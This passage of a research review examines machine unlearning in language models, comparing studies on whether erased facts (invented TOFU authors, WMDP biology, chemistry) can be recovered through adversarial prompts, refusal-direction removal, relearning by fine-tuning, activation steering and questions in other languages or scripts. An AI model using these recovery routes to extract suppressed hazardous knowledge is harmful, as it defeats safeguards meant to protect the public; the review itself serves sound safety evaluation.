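A model that never read about TOFU's invented authors would still guess some answers correctly, because an author's name may suggest a nationality and a prompt may give away part of the answer. The useful baseline is the success rate of the same attacks on such a model. If that baseline were 20 per cent, for example, a rate of 72.8 per cent for the erased model would mean that 53 of the original 67 or so percentage points above it had survived.

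The study's figures have two limitations. Larger models than those tested may store facts or respond to the prompts differently. An automated judge also decided which attacks had succeeded, and a lenient judge will count a fluent, plausible reply as a success even when it gets the fact wrong. NPO tends to leave a model that gives such replies about TOFU's authors. These errors would raise the rates for unlearned models more than the rate for the original, which usually answers correctly, so the true gap might be larger than the one between 72.8 and 87.5 per cent.

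The choice of TOFU could bias the result the other way, because Deeb and Roger's warning about facts learned in fine-tuning applies to it.

### When a recovered answer is only a guess

The LessWrong forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether unlearned models simply refuse to answer. It covers six models, each unlearned on the biology part of WMDP with a different method: RMU, NPO, gradient difference, RMU with ILU, NPO with ILU, and IDK-AP. ILU is an addition that aims to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it doesn't know.

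Earlier research found that a chatbot's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. If unlearning were a kind of refusal, each of the six models should have such a direction, and removing it should restore the answers. Only the RMU model with ILU had a clean one, and removing it reduced that model's refusal rate from 98 per cent to zero. Ordinary refusal doesn't seem to explain the other five models, which agrees with Shone and Dunlap's finding that unlearning methods hide knowledge in more than one way.

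The post compares this probe with two others. One blocks the direction that Arditi and Chughtai studied in RMU, and the other fine-tunes the model on unrelated material. The results differ between methods, so a probe that recovers nothing from one model doesn't show that another model has lost the knowledge. Only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers counted as genuine.

That last figure shows how any multiple-choice recovery test can mislead. Suppose an unlearned model gets 600 questions wrong, and some disturbance makes it answer them again at random. It will get about 150 right. A tester who counts only the questions that went from wrong to right would report 150 recovered facts, though the model recovered none. The same disturbance would also turn some right answers wrong, so a rise in total accuracy is better evidence of recovery. Random controls help for the same reason, and the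 comparison with randomly chosen neurons is one of the better features of Anthropic's study.

### Is suppression enough for a closed model?

A developer could reasonably reply that a hidden fact does no harm if nobody can reach it. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers can't restore a few dozen neurons or remove a direction from the activations, and many never see the probabilities that revealed the right answers in 14 of Anthropic's checkpoints. In these users' hands, a model that produces nonsense when asked about a dangerous technique may be as safe as one that never learned it.

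Suppression could have an advantage over refusal training. A model trained to refuse can still work out the answer, and a clever prompt may elicit it. Suppression doesn't depend on the model judging whether a request is acceptable, because the noise appears whenever the text looks hazardous enough. An attacker therefore has to find wording that asks the question without triggering the noise. Combined with filters and account monitoring, this could make misuse slower and easier to notice.

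Microsoft Research's attacks used only prompts, so they didn't need access to the model's weights. If its figures held for hazardous knowledge in large models, fine-tuning methods like those it tested would add little protection even on a company's own servers. The figures may not hold, because a question about an invented author has a short answer, while a cyberattack needs many correct steps in a row. A suppressed model that got each of ten independent steps right 80 per cent of the time would complete all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. An attacker who can check each step and ask again would do much better.

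Some companies sell a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a private copy of a model on their own data. Deeb and Roger's result suggests that a customer who trains the copy on a modest number of facts they know might recover many that they don't. Developers also keep training their models to add skills or correct faults, which could unintentionally weaken the suppression. A company that relies on suppression would need to repeat the recovery tests after each update and screen the data that customers send.

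Developers cannot take these precautions once a model's weights are published, because anyone can then retrain the model, read its probabilities or repair its neurons. The same would be true of a closed model if its weights were stolen. A low WMDP score is therefore some evidence that a hosted model is harder to misuse, but it is a poor reason to release the weights.

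## How far does erasure in one language carry over to others?

Most research on erasure in language models uses English forget sets, but people can question a multilingual model in dozens of other languages. Erasing a fact in English should remove it everywhere if the model stores the fact once and every language draws on that copy. If each language has its own way of reaching the fact, erasing it in English may leave it accessible in the others.

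### Source languages, query languages and the baseline

Researchers study this by erasing a concept in one language, the source language, and then testing the model in several query languages. With five languages, they make five erased copies of the model, one per source language, and test each copy in all five, which gives 25 scores. Five scores show how well an erasure worked in its own language, and the other 20 show how far it carried over. A high score among those 20 is a sign of cross-lingual leakage.

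A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may never have been able to answer in that language. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught an open model, Gemma2-9B, the TOFU facts about invented authors in English only. Before any erasure, it scored 97 out of 100 on English questions, 86 on German, 47 on Russian, 31 on Turkish and 12 on Chinese. After an erasure in English, it scored 13 in German and 8 in Chinese. These final scores are similar, but the German score had fallen by 73 points and the Chinese score by 4, so the low Chinese score is little evidence that the erasure carried over to Chinese.

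A fairer measure uses three scores from the same query language:

share remaining = (after − never taught) / (before − never taught)

Here "never taught" is the score of a model that never learned the facts, which can still get some credit for a lucky or vague answer. If that score were 5 in both languages, the share remaining would be 10 per cent in German and 43 per cent in Chinese. But the Chinese figure would depend on a gap of just 7 points between "before" and "never taught", which is fewer than three questions on a 40-question test. If the model knew few of the facts in a language before the erasure, no test in that language can show much about the erasure.

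### Script, family and an uneven spread

Xiang and colleagues chose their languages to separate the effects of language family and alphabet. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They translated TOFU into all four languages and ran most of their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, another open model. They erased two of the 200 authors at a time, which gave 40 questions, and repeated the Qwen tests with five different pairs.

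Their main method was direct preference optimization, the chatbot-training technique on which NPO builds. It trained the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the correct answer. For scoring, a separate language model estimated whether the reply and the correct answer implied each other:

score = ½ · [E(reply, answer) + E(answer, reply)] · (1 − C) · (1 − N)

E is the estimated probability that one statement implies the other, C the probability that they contradict each other, and N the probability that they are unrelated. A correct reply in different words can therefore score well. Human raters agreed with this judge on 89 per cent of a sample. ROUGE-L, a common measure based on matching words in the same order, agreed with the raters on only 62 to 68 per cent in the three languages where the researchers checked it.

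The fairest comparison uses a Qwen model that learned the facts in all five languages, because its baselines are all above 90. The table shows its scores on the erased facts, calculated from the average changes that Xiang and colleagues report.

| Source language | English | German | Turkish | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| English | 7 | 50 | 43 | 78 | 92 |
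| German | 56 | 11 | 64 | 76 | 92 |
| Turkish | 63 | 65 | 5 | 86 | 95 |
| Russian | 82 | 82 | 81 | 12 | 93 |
| Chinese | 84 | 82 | 79 | 79 | 10 |

Each erasure worked well in its own language but only partly in other languages. Erasure in English carried over best, but the model could still answer about half the German questions and nearly all the Chinese ones.

Erasure fairly clearly carries over better between languages that share an alphabet. Erasing in English lowered the Turkish score by 49 points and the Russian score by 19, each with a margin of error of 10, even though Russian is more closely related to English. One possible reason is that an author's name is spelled much the same in English, German and Turkish, so an edit that responds to the name's tokens would work in all three, whereas Russian and Chinese write the name in other characters.

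The evidence for language family is weaker. It rests mainly on the comparison between Russian, which fell by 19 points, and Chinese, which fell by 8 with a margin of 5, so the two ranges overlap. Gemma showed a wider gap when it had learned the facts in all five languages. Erasing them in English lowered its Russian score from 97 to 58 and its Chinese score from 90 to 79, while its Turkish score fell from 82 to 6. But these figures come from a single run, and some Gemma results are noisy. For example, in the model that had learned the facts only in English, erasing them in German raised the Chinese score from 12 to 32.

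Xiang and colleagues also conclude that erasure carries over best from English and Chinese, the languages with a lot of training data. The table supports this for English, where erasure lowered scores in the other four languages by 30 points on average. Erasure in Chinese lowered them by only 14 points, less than in German (24) or Turkish (20). A lot of training data doesn't seem to help much when the source language has little in common with the others.

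### Erasing through a language the model can barely use

A Qwen model that had learned the facts only in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, so it could hardly answer English questions about the authors. Yet erasing the facts in English cut its Turkish score to 44.

An additional test helps explain this. The researchers asked questions in one language and told the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. The model that had learned them in English scored 11 on German questions when it answered in German, and 61 points higher when it answered in English. It could evidently retrieve the fact from a German question but not express it in German. Training on English questions can therefore affect facts that the model can only produce in Turkish. Language pairs with larger gains in this test also tended to show more transfer of erasure (correlation 0.50).

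In the same test, English-taught Qwen scored 14 on Chinese questions, but gained 29 points when it could answer in English. A low score before erasure may therefore mean that the model can find the answer but can't write it in the query language. To rule out leakage, a tester would need to measure the baseline with answers in both the query language and the language the model was taught in.

### Where the erasure acts

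Xiang and colleagues then looked for the layers in which the erasure takes effect. They compared activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In Qwen's early and middle layers, the activations for an English question and its translation were almost as similar after the erasure as before. Differences appeared in the later layers, where the model turns its internal result into words of a particular language. They also compared each question's activations before and after erasure, and found little change over roughly the first two thirds of the layers.

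This would explain the uneven transfer. If the languages share a store of facts and the edit mainly affects the steps that put a fact into English words, other languages lose the fact only to the extent that they use the same late steps. It also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that gradient ascent and NPO suppress an answer shortly before the output. But the researchers acknowledge that similar activations don't prove that the model is retrieving a fact. Even unrelated questions produce activations with high cosine similarity in these models, so only the changes between models are informative.

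The researchers also found that the erased model's activations remained far from those of the original Qwen, which was not trained on TOFU. They read this as another sign that the knowledge is still there, but the comparison is poor. The erased model should retain information about the other 198 authors, so even perfect erasure would not return it to the original's state. The right reference would be a version of Qwen trained on only those 198 authors from TOFU.

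Better evidence comes from an attempt to reverse the erasure. The researchers erased a different group of authors from the taught model and calculated the average direction in which its activations on English questions shifted. Subtracting that direction from the activations of the model under test restored about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 per cent in Gemma, while random directions of the same size restored much less. The English direction also restored answers in the other languages. When the direction was calculated from Chinese questions instead, Qwen's best scores ranged from 38 in Russian to 68 in English.

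The recovered facts must have come from the erased model's own weights, because the direction was an average over questions about other authors, and a single direction could hardly supply the answers to 40 different questions. This evidence is cleaner than that from the experiments on image generators that borrowed features of the erased concept itself. However, the recovery rates are upper limits, because the researchers tuned the strength and position of the correction on the same questions they scored.

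The correction also worked on Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, with best scores between 42 and 81 depending on the method and language, so easy reversal is not limited to methods that train the model to reply "I don't know". It is less certain that the correction would work for dangerous knowledge. The tests used a few simple facts that the models had learned in an extra round of training, and a model may store knowledge from its original training differently.

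### Forgetting that stays mostly in one language

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, conclude that forgetting is mostly confined to the source language. They worked with Aya-Expanse-8B, an open model designed for many languages, and taught it TOFU in ten: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They then erased two authors in one language at a time. Instead of marking written answers, they calculated how probable the model found the correct one:

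score = P(answer | question)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The result is an average probability per token, so long and short answers are comparable.

The study compared NPO, gradient difference, and gradient difference with a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original ones. The table shows scores on the erased facts in seven of the ten languages after erasure in English. The "never taught" model learned only about the other 198 authors.

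| Query language | Before | Never taught | Gradient difference | With KL penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

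The NPO column supports the conclusion in *Multilingual Amnesia*, but the other columns support it much less. By the formula for the share remaining, 67 per cent of the erased knowledge was left in French after NPO, and 3 per cent after gradient difference with the KL penalty. Farashah and colleagues call the pattern of transfer largely independent of the method because the three sets of results correlate at 0.77 to 0.92. These correlations show that the same language pairs tend to score high or low under each method, but the methods can still leave very different amounts of knowledge behind, as they did in French.

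NPO also erased less in English, where its score stayed at 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the never-taught model and 0.00 for the other two methods. NPO's updates shrink as the forget text becomes less probable, so it probably changed the model less. A fair comparison of leakage would tune the methods to the same English score.

For example, TOFU credits one of its invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, with the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After erasure in English with gradient difference, the model gave him a made-up award when asked in English but still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After erasure in French, it could not name the prize in either language, and its French answer repeated part of his name over and over.

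That example reflects a wider imbalance in the results. With the KL penalty, erasing in English left a score of 0.35 in Russian, but erasing in Russian left only 0.19 in English, and erasing in Indonesian left only 0.06 in English. In the five-language Qwen model, by contrast, erasing in English affected German, Turkish and Russian more than erasing in those languages affected English.

Farashah and colleagues also used a database of linguistic features to measure how far apart each pair of the ten languages is. Differences in syntax, meaning how a language builds sentences, predicted transfer best. The correlations were 0.35 to 0.40, which, when squared, means that syntax accounts for only about 12 to 16 per cent of the variation. The evidence is also weaker than 90 independent results would be, because the 90 directed pairs involve only ten languages, each of which appears in 18 pairs.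 Syntax and script leave much unexplained. Korean, for example, has a very different grammar from English and its own alphabet, but lost almost as much as French.

The results for stereotypes differed from those for facts. A stereotype is a broad association, so it seems closer to a harmful concept than a single fact such as an author's birthplace. Farashah and colleagues trained Aya on questions that link a trait such as wealth to a nationality, and rewarded it for answering "Unknown". Training in English made stereotyped answers much rarer in every language they tested. But the model only had to learn a general preference for "Unknown", which was an option in every question, and it could do that without losing the association. The test therefore shows that a cautious habit spreads between languages, but doesn't show that the stereotypes were removed.

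### Strong transfer with heavy damage

A third study, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, September 2026), found that erasure spreads widely, and often too widely. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B about recent events in ten languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. They chose events that happened after the model's release, so it was unlikely to know about them already. Each fact to erase was paired with a similar fact to keep. For example, if the model was to forget the damage caused by Hurricane Helene, it should still remember the damage caused by Hurricane Milton.

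The researchers tested six methods, most of them forms of gradient ascent or NPO, and scored written answers by ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results for four. "Source" is the score when the question was in the same language as the erasure, and "other" is the average score over all other query languages.

| Model | Erased facts, source | Erased facts, other | Kept facts, source | Kept facts, other |
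|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Never taught the erased facts | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Gradient difference | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |

Shao and colleagues describe the forgetting as incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages than in the source language. But a model that had never learned the erased facts scored 0.208, since a plausible wrong answer often shares some words with the right one. On average, every method pushed scores in the other languages below that level, so by this measure the typical problem was excessive forgetting.

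The results behind these averages are very uneven. With gradient difference, erasing in Bengali left a score of 0.519 in English, while erasing in English left only 0.009 in Bengali. The English answers after the Bengali erasure clearly still contained much of the knowledge. But 0.009 is so far below 0.208 that the model was probably no longer writing sensible answers in Bengali. The imbalance may arise because smaller multilingual models do much of their processing in a shared space organised around a dominant language, which is how Xiang and colleagues explain their own results. Training that disrupts this space through English might then damage Bengali badly, while training through Bengali leaves much of the English processing intact.

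Much of the apparent transfer was a general loss of knowledge in languages that the retain set didn't cover. NPO barely affected the kept facts in the source language, where the retain set protected them, but in other languages their score fell from 0.763 to 0.391. That drop of 0.372 is more than half the 0.655 drop for the erased facts in the same languages. With gradient difference, the score for the kept facts fell by almost 90 per cent as much as the score for the erased ones.

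The study also tested whether a developer can confine forgetting to one language. None of the six methods achieved this. Scores on the erased facts in other languages should have stayed near 0.807, but the highest was 0.179. In the worst cases, scores on the kept facts in other languages fell just as badly. After NPO in Arabic, the model scored 0.596 on the kept facts in Arabic and an average of 0.030 in the other nine languages.

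### Why the studies disagree

The three studies erased very different amounts. Xiang and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues removed two authors out of 200, while Shao and colleagues removed as many facts as they kept. The studies also used different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. *Multilingual Amnesia* used a rate four times as high as Xiang and colleagues did, and *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* used rates two to ten times as high as theirs. Larger changes to the weights are more likely to affect processing that several languages share, which would produce more transfer and more damage.

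Scores on the kept facts help test this explanation. When Xiang and colleagues erased authors in English from the five-language Qwen model, the German score fell by 45 points on the erased authors and by only 1 on the others, so the transfer was selective. In Aya, gradient difference with the KL penalty lowered the French score by 0.83 on the erased facts and by 0.18 on the kept ones, so some of the fall was general damage, and in Llama that damage was severe.

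The same loss can also look different depending on the measure. Suppose a correct answer has 20 tokens and only one of them, perhaps the name of a city, carries the fact. If an erasure cuts the probability of that token to 0.001 but leaves the other 19 at 0.98, the score in *Multilingual Amnesia* is still about 0.69. The model would almost never write the correct city, so someone marking its written answers would call the fact forgotten, while the average probability would suggest that most of it remained. A score like NPO's 0.68 in French could therefore reflect considerable leakage or very little. ROUGE-L can be misleading in a similar way, because an answer that gets the city wrong still earns points for all its ordinary words.

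Differences between the models may also matter, since each study used a different model and none tested its model with another study's settings. The results from Xiang and colleagues are the best guide to what a small, careful erasure does, because they combine high baselines with little harm to other facts. They suggest that an erasure in English carries over partly to languages that use the same alphabet and only slightly to Chinese.

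### Thirty-three leaks in 1,116 trials

The Microsoft Research study that attacked unlearned models with English prompts also tested other languages, and those results seem to point the other way. For the study's paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), researchers translated 40 questions about erased TOFU facts into seven languages and put them to models unlearned with four fine-tuning methods. The models leaked the facts in only 33 of 1,116 trials, just under 3 per cent, as 何 (2026) reported in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*. None of the leaks occurred in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

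*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* compares this rate with the success rate of adversarial prompts in English, which was above 70 per cent for the same methods. The translated questions were plain, so the comparison varies both the language and the type of prompt. It shows that adversarial English prompts recover more than plain translated questions, but isolating the effect of language would require the leakage rate for plain questions in English.

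The untouched model's leak rate matters even more, because TOFU was written in English and a model that learned it only in English may be unable to answer in other languages even before unlearning. Qwen, trained that way, scored between 10 and 15 in four other languages. If the untouched model in Microsoft's test also leaked in 3 per cent of trials, the erasure achieved nothing in those languages, whereas if it leaked in 30 per cent, the erasure removed nine tenths of the leaks. The result of 33 leaks in 1,116 trials is consistent with both possibilities, so it isn't evidence that erasure in English protects other languages.

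Bad translations probably don't explain the low rate. The researchers translated the questions back into English and found them close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.886. The scoring is a more serious concern, since a leak counted only if the reply passed a threshold on ROUGE-L. Farashah and colleagues dropped ROUGE from their own study because it works poorly for languages such as Arabic, where words take many forms. One widely used program for calculating ROUGE also ignores all characters except unaccented Latin letters and digits, so it would give any reply in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese script a score of zero. If the researchers used that program with its standard settings, that would explain why exactly those three languages showed no leaks.

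### Image generators

There is much less evidence for image generators. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, a collection of tests for erased text-to-image models, includes prompts in five European languages. These are a narrow sample, because many European words resemble their English equivalents, such as the French "nudité" for "nudity". A text encoder may split both words into some of the same pieces, so an edit made in English could affect both. Results for these languages may not hold for Chinese, Arabic or Hindi.

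Testing whether erasure carries over to another language requires knowing whether the original model could draw the concept from a prompt in that language. The CLIP encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion learned mostly from English captions and may not connect a Hindi word with any picture. If it doesn't, an erased model's failure to draw the concept from a Hindi prompt is not evidence that the erasure worked in Hindi. Leakage is a more realistic danger in newer generators that use a multilingual language model as their text encoder, since these can follow prompts in many languages before any erasure.

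Simple geometry shows why an edit based on one English word may miss its translation. Let u be the English word's vector, scaled to length 1, and v the vector for the translation. An edit that removes only the direction u leaves

v′ = v − (v·u)u

and the length of what is left, as a share of the original length, is

‖v′‖ / ‖v‖ = √(1 − cos²)

where cos is the cosine similarity between u and v. If it is 0.7, the translation keeps √(1 − 0.49), or 71 per cent, of its length. Even at 0.95, it keeps 31 per cent. The relationship is far from proportional, so two vectors that look nearly identical by cosine similarity can still differ by a substantial amount.

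These percentages don't predict how often the concept will appear. Suppose the translation's vector is (0.7, 0.71), where the first number is the part in the English word's direction. The edit leaves (0, 0.71). If the second number encodes only that the word is French, the model has nothing left to draw the concept from. If it also encodes some of the meaning, the model may still draw the concept in full, because the cross-attention layers can respond strongly to a vector much shorter than the original. High similarity can also come from features that most prompts share, and removing the shared direction would then erase little of the meaning. Only a direct test can settle this, by generating pictures from the translated prompt with both the original and the edited model and counting how often the concept appears in each model's pictures.

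## What makes erasure hold across languages?

If languages share a store of facts, editing that store should erase a fact in all of them. Two remedies rely on this idea. Subspace projection removes directions in the weights that several languages share, and MUTE edits a single layer where the languages' activations converge. A third remedy, COVER, leaves the erasure method unchanged and chooses which languages to run it in.

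### Removing the directions that languages share

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested a projection method of their own called UNLEARN. Training a model on the forget set changes its weights mainly in certain directions. UNLEARN looks for a small number of these directions, compares them with the directions in which unrelated tasks change the weights, and keeps what is particular to the forget set. If w is the list of weights and the directions b₁ to bₖ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, projection in its general form gives

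w′ = w − (w·b₁)b₁ − … − (w·bₖ)bₖ

UNLEARN protects harmless abilities by comparing the target task with other tasks and leaving the directions they share out of the erasure. CIR similarly filters out the part of an activation that many texts share.

Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU, the set of facts about invented authors, from English into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters, which made seven variants. They erased the facts about a tenth of the authors and counted forgetting as successful when the p-value was above 0.1. They describe the p-value as a comparison with the original model, but their models score as low as 10⁻²⁴ before any erasure. Such a low score makes sense only if the comparison is with a model that never learned the facts, as in TOFU's own design.

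The table shows results for Aya-23, an open multilingual model. "Utility kept" is the model's general ability in each language after erasure, as a share of its ability before.

| Language | p-value after erasure in English | Utility kept | p-value in English after erasure in this language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 | 92% | 0.315 |
| Italian | 0.263 | 88% | 0.229 |
| Spanish | 0.248 | 81% | 0.192 |
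| Chinese, Latin letters | 0.153 | 81% | 0.086 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.149 | 78% | 0.134 |
| Chinese | 0.046 | 54% | 0.0005 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 65% | 0.008 |

Erasure in English passed the test everywhere except in Hindi and Chinese written in their own scripts, where it also did the most damage. When Lizzo and Heck erased the facts jointly in every language except the one being tested, the p-value rose to 0.201 for Hindi and 0.124 for Chinese, and the model kept more of its utility in both. They report that joint erasure helped every held-out language, but Spanish scored 0.165, lower than after erasure in English alone. That difference may mean little, because a p-value doesn't measure how much a model has forgotten.

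When Lizzo and Heck erased the facts from Llama 3 in English and tested it in Spanish, UNLEARN passed with a p-value of 0.197 and all six rival methods failed. UNLEARN kept 86 per cent of the model's Spanish utility, compared with 71 per cent for FLAT, the best rival on utility, and 8 per cent for gradient difference. The test can't establish Lizzo and Heck's conclusion that most methods fail to remove facts outside the language of the erasure. A low p-value means that the model differs from one that never learned the facts, and a model that writes gibberish differs too. Gradient ascent left Llama 3 with no measurable utility in Spanish and a p-value near 10⁻²¹, so the low p-value probably reflects broken answers rather than remaining knowledge of the facts.

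A further experiment separated the directions that all the languages share from those that belong to one language. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the target facts in every language but left its general ability strong. The paper's abstract says that this removal harms every language, but the harm it refers to is the intended forgetting. Removing one language's own directions made the model forget the facts in that language only, with a modest loss of utility. None of the six methods that Shao and colleagues tested could confine forgetting to one language.

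A model therefore seems to need both the shared part and a language's own part to recall a fact in that language. Removing the Hindi part suppresses the fact in Hindi, but the fact must still be in the weights, because the model can state it in Spanish. Removing the shared part leaves each language's own part, which might help the model relearn the fact. Lizzo and Heck ran no relearning test, so how much is left is unknown. UNLEARN may also have an easier task with TOFU than with dangerous knowledge, because the model learns TOFU's facts in a short round of fine-tuning, which may change the weights in only a few directions.

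### Editing the layer where languages converge

MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) is based on evidence that a model's early layers handle the surface form of each language, its middle layers represent meaning, and its last layers turn that meaning back into words. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) use two measurements to find the middle layers.

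Centered kernel alignment (CKA) tests whether a layer organises the same questions in the same way in two languages. For each language, it builds a table of how similar the activations for every pair of questions are. If K and L are the tables for English and German,

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how closely two tables vary together. A value of 1 means that questions which are close together in English are also close together in German, in the same proportions. MUTE averages this over all pairs of languages.

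The other measurement, LRDS (Linguistic Regions Development Score), measures how strongly activations cluster by language. It is the average similarity between activations for different questions in the same language, minus the average for different questions in different languages. A score near zero means that activations for two different questions are, on average, no more similar when the questions share a language.

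A layer qualifies if its CKA is at least the model's average and its LRDS is at most α times the lowest LRDS in any layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, with α at 2.5, layers 8 to 23 of 32 qualified. The researchers set α separately for each model, between 1.5 and 4.4, and recommend choosing it by looking at the curves, so the procedure still involves judgement. For RMU and SimNPO, MUTE then picks the earliest qualifying layer where CKA peaks, which was layer 9 in Llama. It freezes the other layers and runs the erasure on that one.

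Li and colleagues used high-school chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned three models on exam questions in every test language, erased the chemistry in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested the models in those three languages and four to nine others. The table gives average accuracy over all the languages. Some of these averages were calculated from the results for each language.

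| Model and method | Layer edited | Chosen by MUTE | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before erasure | – | – | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| Llama, RMU | 2 | No | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| Llama, RMU | 9 | Yes | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama, RMU | 30 | No | 74.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 3 | No | 0.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 9 | Yes | 0.0% | 58.6% |
| Qwen before erasure | – | – | 42.6% | 14.8% |
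| Qwen, RMU | 12 | No | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, RMU | 19 | Yes | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| BLOOM before erasure | – | – | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| BLOOM, RMU | 5 | Yes | 0.0% | 6.4% |

The results for RMU on Llama support the idea well. Editing layer 2 severely damaged performance in languages not used for the erasure, reducing German accuracy on history and law from 58 to 1 per cent, while editing layer 30 erased almost nothing. Editing layer 9 avoided both problems. It worked about as well when the researchers erased in German, French and Italian instead, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of languages.

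The other rows make the rule for choosing a layer look less reliable. SimNPO did slightly better on history and law at layer 3, which is outside the qualifying range, than at layer 9. In Qwen, layer 12 is also outside the range, but editing it erased far more chemistry than editing the chosen layer, with a loss of less than two points on history and law. BLOOM had so little knowledge of either subject before editing that its result is weak evidence. The tests consistently show that edits near the output fail, but not that the layers where languages converge most are the best place to edit.

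### Did MUTE remove the knowledge?

Li and colleagues say that MUTE removes knowledge instead of suppressing it. Their evidence comes from a probe called the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The probability it gave the correct chemistry answer in English fell from 29.4 per cent before erasure to 1.5 per cent after RMU at layer 9.

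RMU would produce that fall even if the knowledge survived, because it distorts the activations that the lens decodes. The same problem affected the classifiers that failed to find answers in models edited with CUT.

The sizes of the figures also suggest disruption. Before the model was taught these questions, the lens gave the correct answer 23 per cent. A model that had only lost what it was taught should return to about that level, not fall to 1.5 per cent. Accuracy shows the same pattern. The original Llama answered 12 per cent of the English chemistry questions correctly, and the erased one answered 2 per cent. The questions come from MMLU, where guessing would score about 25 per cent if the model always gave a valid letter. Scores this low probably mean that the model often fails to give a usable answer.

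The paper doesn't include a relearning test, which would have been more informative. Other researchers have found that models edited with ordinary RMU regain most of their lost accuracy after brief retraining. MUTE changes one layer while ordinary RMU changes several, so there is no obvious reason to expect MUTE to erase concepts more thoroughly.

### Mapping the routes to a fact

A user can ask about an erased fact in one language and request the answer in another, so there are more ways to reach the fact than there are languages. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to map these routes across 174 combinations of language and script. They call the benchmark a tensor, meaning a table with more than two dimensions. Each entry records the probability of the right answer for one combination of wording and the languages used to teach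 the model the fact, erase it, ask about it and answer.

Testing every pair of question and answer languages would mean over 30,000 routes for each model, so the researchers tested only some of them. They varied the question language, the answer language, or both together, with English or the language of learning as the fixed point. They taught three small open models the facts in 27 languages, one language per copy, and erased them from each copy separately with SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU, producing 243 erased models. To calculate the share of knowledge remaining in each, they used a matching model that never learned the erased facts as the baseline.

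In earlier comparisons, a method could appear to leak less just because it had trained for longer. Skow and colleagues also corrected this, by stopping each erasure at the first checkpoint where at least 95 per cent of the knowledge was gone in the language used for the erasure. The table shows the percentage of knowledge removed on three kinds of route, where 100 means the model matches one that never learned the facts.

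| Method | Same language as erasure | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages at least 90% erased | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97 | 91 | 82 | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100 | 96 | 111 | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100 | 91 | 64 | 18% | 75% |

The paper states that fewer than 20 per cent of alternative routes closed as fully as the direct one. That fits the results for RMU but is hard to reconcile with those for gradient difference, which erased at least 90 per cent of the knowledge in 71 per cent of the other languages. Gradient difference did this partly by overshooting, as its average of 111 means that the right answers became less probable than in a model that had never learned them. Even so, it left about a quarter of the knowledge in the worst language.

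These figures cover only the languages in which the model could state the facts before erasure. That was about 54 per cent of the other languages on average, and only 30 per cent for Llama. A benchmark of 174 languages can therefore test leakage in far fewer than 174 languages for any one model.

Erasing a fact in one script can leave it accessible in another, even within the same language. In one example, researchers erased a fact using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when they asked in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked the same question in Hindi's own script. The edit seems to have depended on the written form of the question. UNLEARN carried over better between the two scripts in Aya-23, although the studies used different models and measures.

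### Choosing the languages to erase in

COVER takes a fixed budget, such as three languages, and looks for the set most likely to affect all the others. It needs only harmless text in each language and access to the model before the erasure. For each harmless example i, it compares the activations in a source language s with those for the same and other examples in a target language t:

margin = similarity(i in s, i in t) − highest similarity(i in s, any other example in t)

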